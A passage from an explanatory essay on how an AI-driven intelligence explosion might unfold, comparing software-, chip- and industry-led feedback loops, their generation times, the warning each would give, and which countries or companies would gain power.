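More importantly, the simple formula assumes that plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. If a research project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, AI that does 17% of them can make the project at most 1.2 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, so the share would have to keep rising above 17%. How fast it can rise is unknown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody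 has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

### A stronger lever against a shorter cycle

The threshold also gives no information about how long anything takes. Suppose each software cycle lasts three months and makes AI 30% more efficient, while a chip generation takes two years and makes chips eight times as good. After two years, both have improved about eightfold, because eight gains of 30% multiply to about 8.2. But the AI researchers can use each software gain as it arrives. After one year, the software is already 2.9 times as efficient, while the new chips have contributed nothing.

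These numbers favor hardware. The number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, so an eightfold gain in two years would take three doublings instead of one. Software that doubles in efficiency every six months gains 41% per quarter, or 16-fold in two years. But the comparison also assumes that software gains don't shrink. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last (30%, 27%, 24.3% and so on), the eight cycles give only a 4.7-fold gain, less than the single eightfold gain from the chips.

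So the two claims are compatible. Hardware research may need less automation to eventually make growth explosive, but software can still produce the first acceleration because its gains arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues focus on software for a similar reason.

Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from the doubling time. A loop that takes one month and doubles its output has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two months and quadruples it, but the one-month loop's gains compound twice as often. For growth to reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink toward zero.

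He illustrates this with an old model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research. Each doubling then makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the following doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. If making a new generation of chips can never take less than six months, computers still double in speed four times in the first four years, but only twice a year after that. By the tenth year they are about 65,000 times as fast as at the start. That is still far more than the 32-fold gain without AI researchers, but the doublings no longer get faster.

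The same correction applies to the six-year simulation and to most other models in which growth reaches infinity. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite growth. Something a model leaves out must become important before the date when it predicts infinite growth, and Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely candidate. He expects the growth rate to climb from human speed to some much higher machine speed, stay there for a while, and then fall as the room for improvement runs out.

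Chan and colleagues' estimate of the speed of a software explosion shows how much the delay matters. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives an *r* of about 1.4, and start with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

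But by then a doubling takes only about two weeks. If training a model still took three months, each run would have to deliver six doublings, a 64-fold gain. Chan and colleagues say that their figure holds only if no other bottleneck emerges, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. The seventeen-month estimate therefore seems to apply to a company that can make most of its improvements without retraining, or can greatly shorten its training runs.

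Ord and Forethought disagree about how much progress short feedback loops can make without the long ones. One round of improvement can take seconds, when an AI rewrites the program that organizes its own work, or decades, when it requires a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography. Forethought expects companies to automate the quick parts first and the resulting AI to shorten the rest, so the slowest parts wouldn't determine the overall speed. Ord thinks the quickest loops would soon stall, since each improves only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. An AI that keeps rewriting its own tools while the underlying model stays the same will probably make some progress and then run out of things to fix.

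Ord's point seems right for loops of seconds or days. It is less clearly right for loops of a few months, in which a company can train a new model and change nearly everything except the chips. If most of the important changes can be made within three months, software can improve a lot without new hardware. But software progress will have to wait for hardware if many important algorithms work only on new kinds of chip.

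### Forecasts that start with programmers or with the economy

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the intelligence explosion starts with software. AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and then takes over the rest of AI research, and AI far beyond human ability follows around the end of the year. The group has since updated its forecasts, so March 2027 shouldn't be read as its current estimate. Still, AI progress has kept up with the scenario better than many people expected. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

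Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But being ahead of schedule on assisted research is weak evidence about the scenario's later steps, in which AI replaces human judgment. Chan and colleagues make a more limited extrapolation that if METR's time horizons keep doubling about every three months, then by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. That date also comes mostly from tasks with clear scores.

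In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), by contrast, growth depends on broad automation from the beginning. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do a growing share of all the tasks in the economy, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model's date for full automation depends on how much effective compute the user thinks automating everything will take. Ege Erdil, who helped to build GATE, expected in 2025 that automating all remote work would take about 20 years.

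Much of the gap between the 2027 and mid-2040s forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI must be able to do before growth takes off. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how fast AI is improving and still be many years apart. In *AI 2027*, AI needs to master the work of one kind of company, which it can practice on that company's own computers. If growth instead depends on broad automation, AI must master a large part of all human work, including the parts with few records and slow feedback.

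Anthropic's acceleration is evidence for a software start, but if the software loop later stalls for lack of chips, the rest of the forecast will depend on the kind of feedback that GATE models.

### How much warning each start would give

A software explosion would begin out of sight, because outsiders see neither a company's internal models nor how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's acceleration is an example. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the models the public could use could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

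Even someone inside the company might not notice the threshold. Suppose research would become half as productive each year without feedback, a development cycle takes six months, and the ratio of feedback to rising difficulty has just reached 1.1. By Burtsev's formula for slow amplification, a small gain in AI's research ability would then grow by only about 5% a year, too little to distinguish from noise on any benchmark. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never prove that growth will keep accelerating, because the returns may change later. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are alarming, but they are consistent with several very different futures.

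The warning would therefore be unclear at first, and little time would be left to act once it became clear. On Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would be ten times as fast 17 months after AI had taken over software research. If a parliament then took a year to pass a law, a decade's worth of progress at the earlier rate would happen in that time.

More information from AI companies would help. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labor. Ord would like companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining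 and reinforcement learning. The spending figures would help forecasters estimate whether the loop can sustain itself, and the generation times would help them estimate how quickly it could grow if it can.

An explosion that started with chip design would give more notice. AI might learn to design excellent chips just as secretly, but the factory that makes them usually belongs to another company. If the delay were similar to the 26 months for Google's Trillium, a government that knew about an unusually good design at tape-out might have a year or two before the new chips had much effect. Rising orders at chipmakers and their suppliers would be another sign, though they could also reflect growing demand for ordinary chips.

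Physical expansion would be the easiest to notice, because mines, power plants and factories are visible from the air and, in Binder's model, total production takes several years to double. Governments might still not respond, because they might welcome the growth or fear falling behind.

The order in which AI gains these abilities also affects which dangers people could defend against in time. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to speed up together in mainly digital fields such as computer security. They are more worried about biology, because AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. This gap would be widest after a software start, when AI could do the research but not the manufacturing. AI with strong real-world task skill could also help make and distribute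 the vaccines.

### Who would hold the advantage

In a software explosion, whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms would have the largest research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. At 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's models. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and limits on parallel work might make most of those researchers redundant. But even two million would be far more than the few thousand people who now work at a leading AI company.

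Forethought expects such an explosion to happen first in the United States, where most AI chips and leading companies are. If it went far enough, it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. A small lead would also matter more. If progress were ten times faster than today, a competitor four months behind would be missing 40 months of progress at today's pace. A four-month gap is realistic, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about that much. They also warn that rival states might foresee this and threaten or take preemptive action.

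The leader's advantage depends on whether others can copy its improvements, but secrecy could also slow the leader itself. Burtsev extends his model to several companies that learn from each other through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own research, too low to sustain acceleration, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances. Their combined ratio is 1.1, so the pair accelerates although neither could alone. If secrecy cuts the exchange to 0.2, the combined ratio is 0.9 and the acceleration dies out. A company just below the threshold that keeps secrets to protect its lead might therefore slow everyone down, including itself. A company well above the threshold would not have this reason to share.

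Once an intelligence explosion depends on better chips, the companies that design and make them share control of it. Forethought names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as likely participants besides the United States, and concludes that power would be more widely distributed. More countries would be involved, but each indispensable member of the supply chain could also block the others. ASML is the only company that makes machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the Dutch government, or another government with influence over it, could delay everyone else.

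If growth depends on building factories, mines and power plants, China and the Gulf states have better prospects. Forethought cites their industrial strength and permissive regulation, and suggests that authoritarian governments might generally find it easier to expand industry quickly. It expects power to be most widely spread in this case, because so many industries would have to take part. Power could still be concentrated within countries, because a government that no longer needed human workers would have less reason to listen to them.

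In the bumpy scenario, the advantage could shift from one country to another. An American company might gain the equivalent of one GPT-sized leap in a few months and then find that further progress required far more chips than it could buy. A country that was behind in algorithms but could build power plants and chip factories faster would then have years to catch up, especially if it could copy the company's software.
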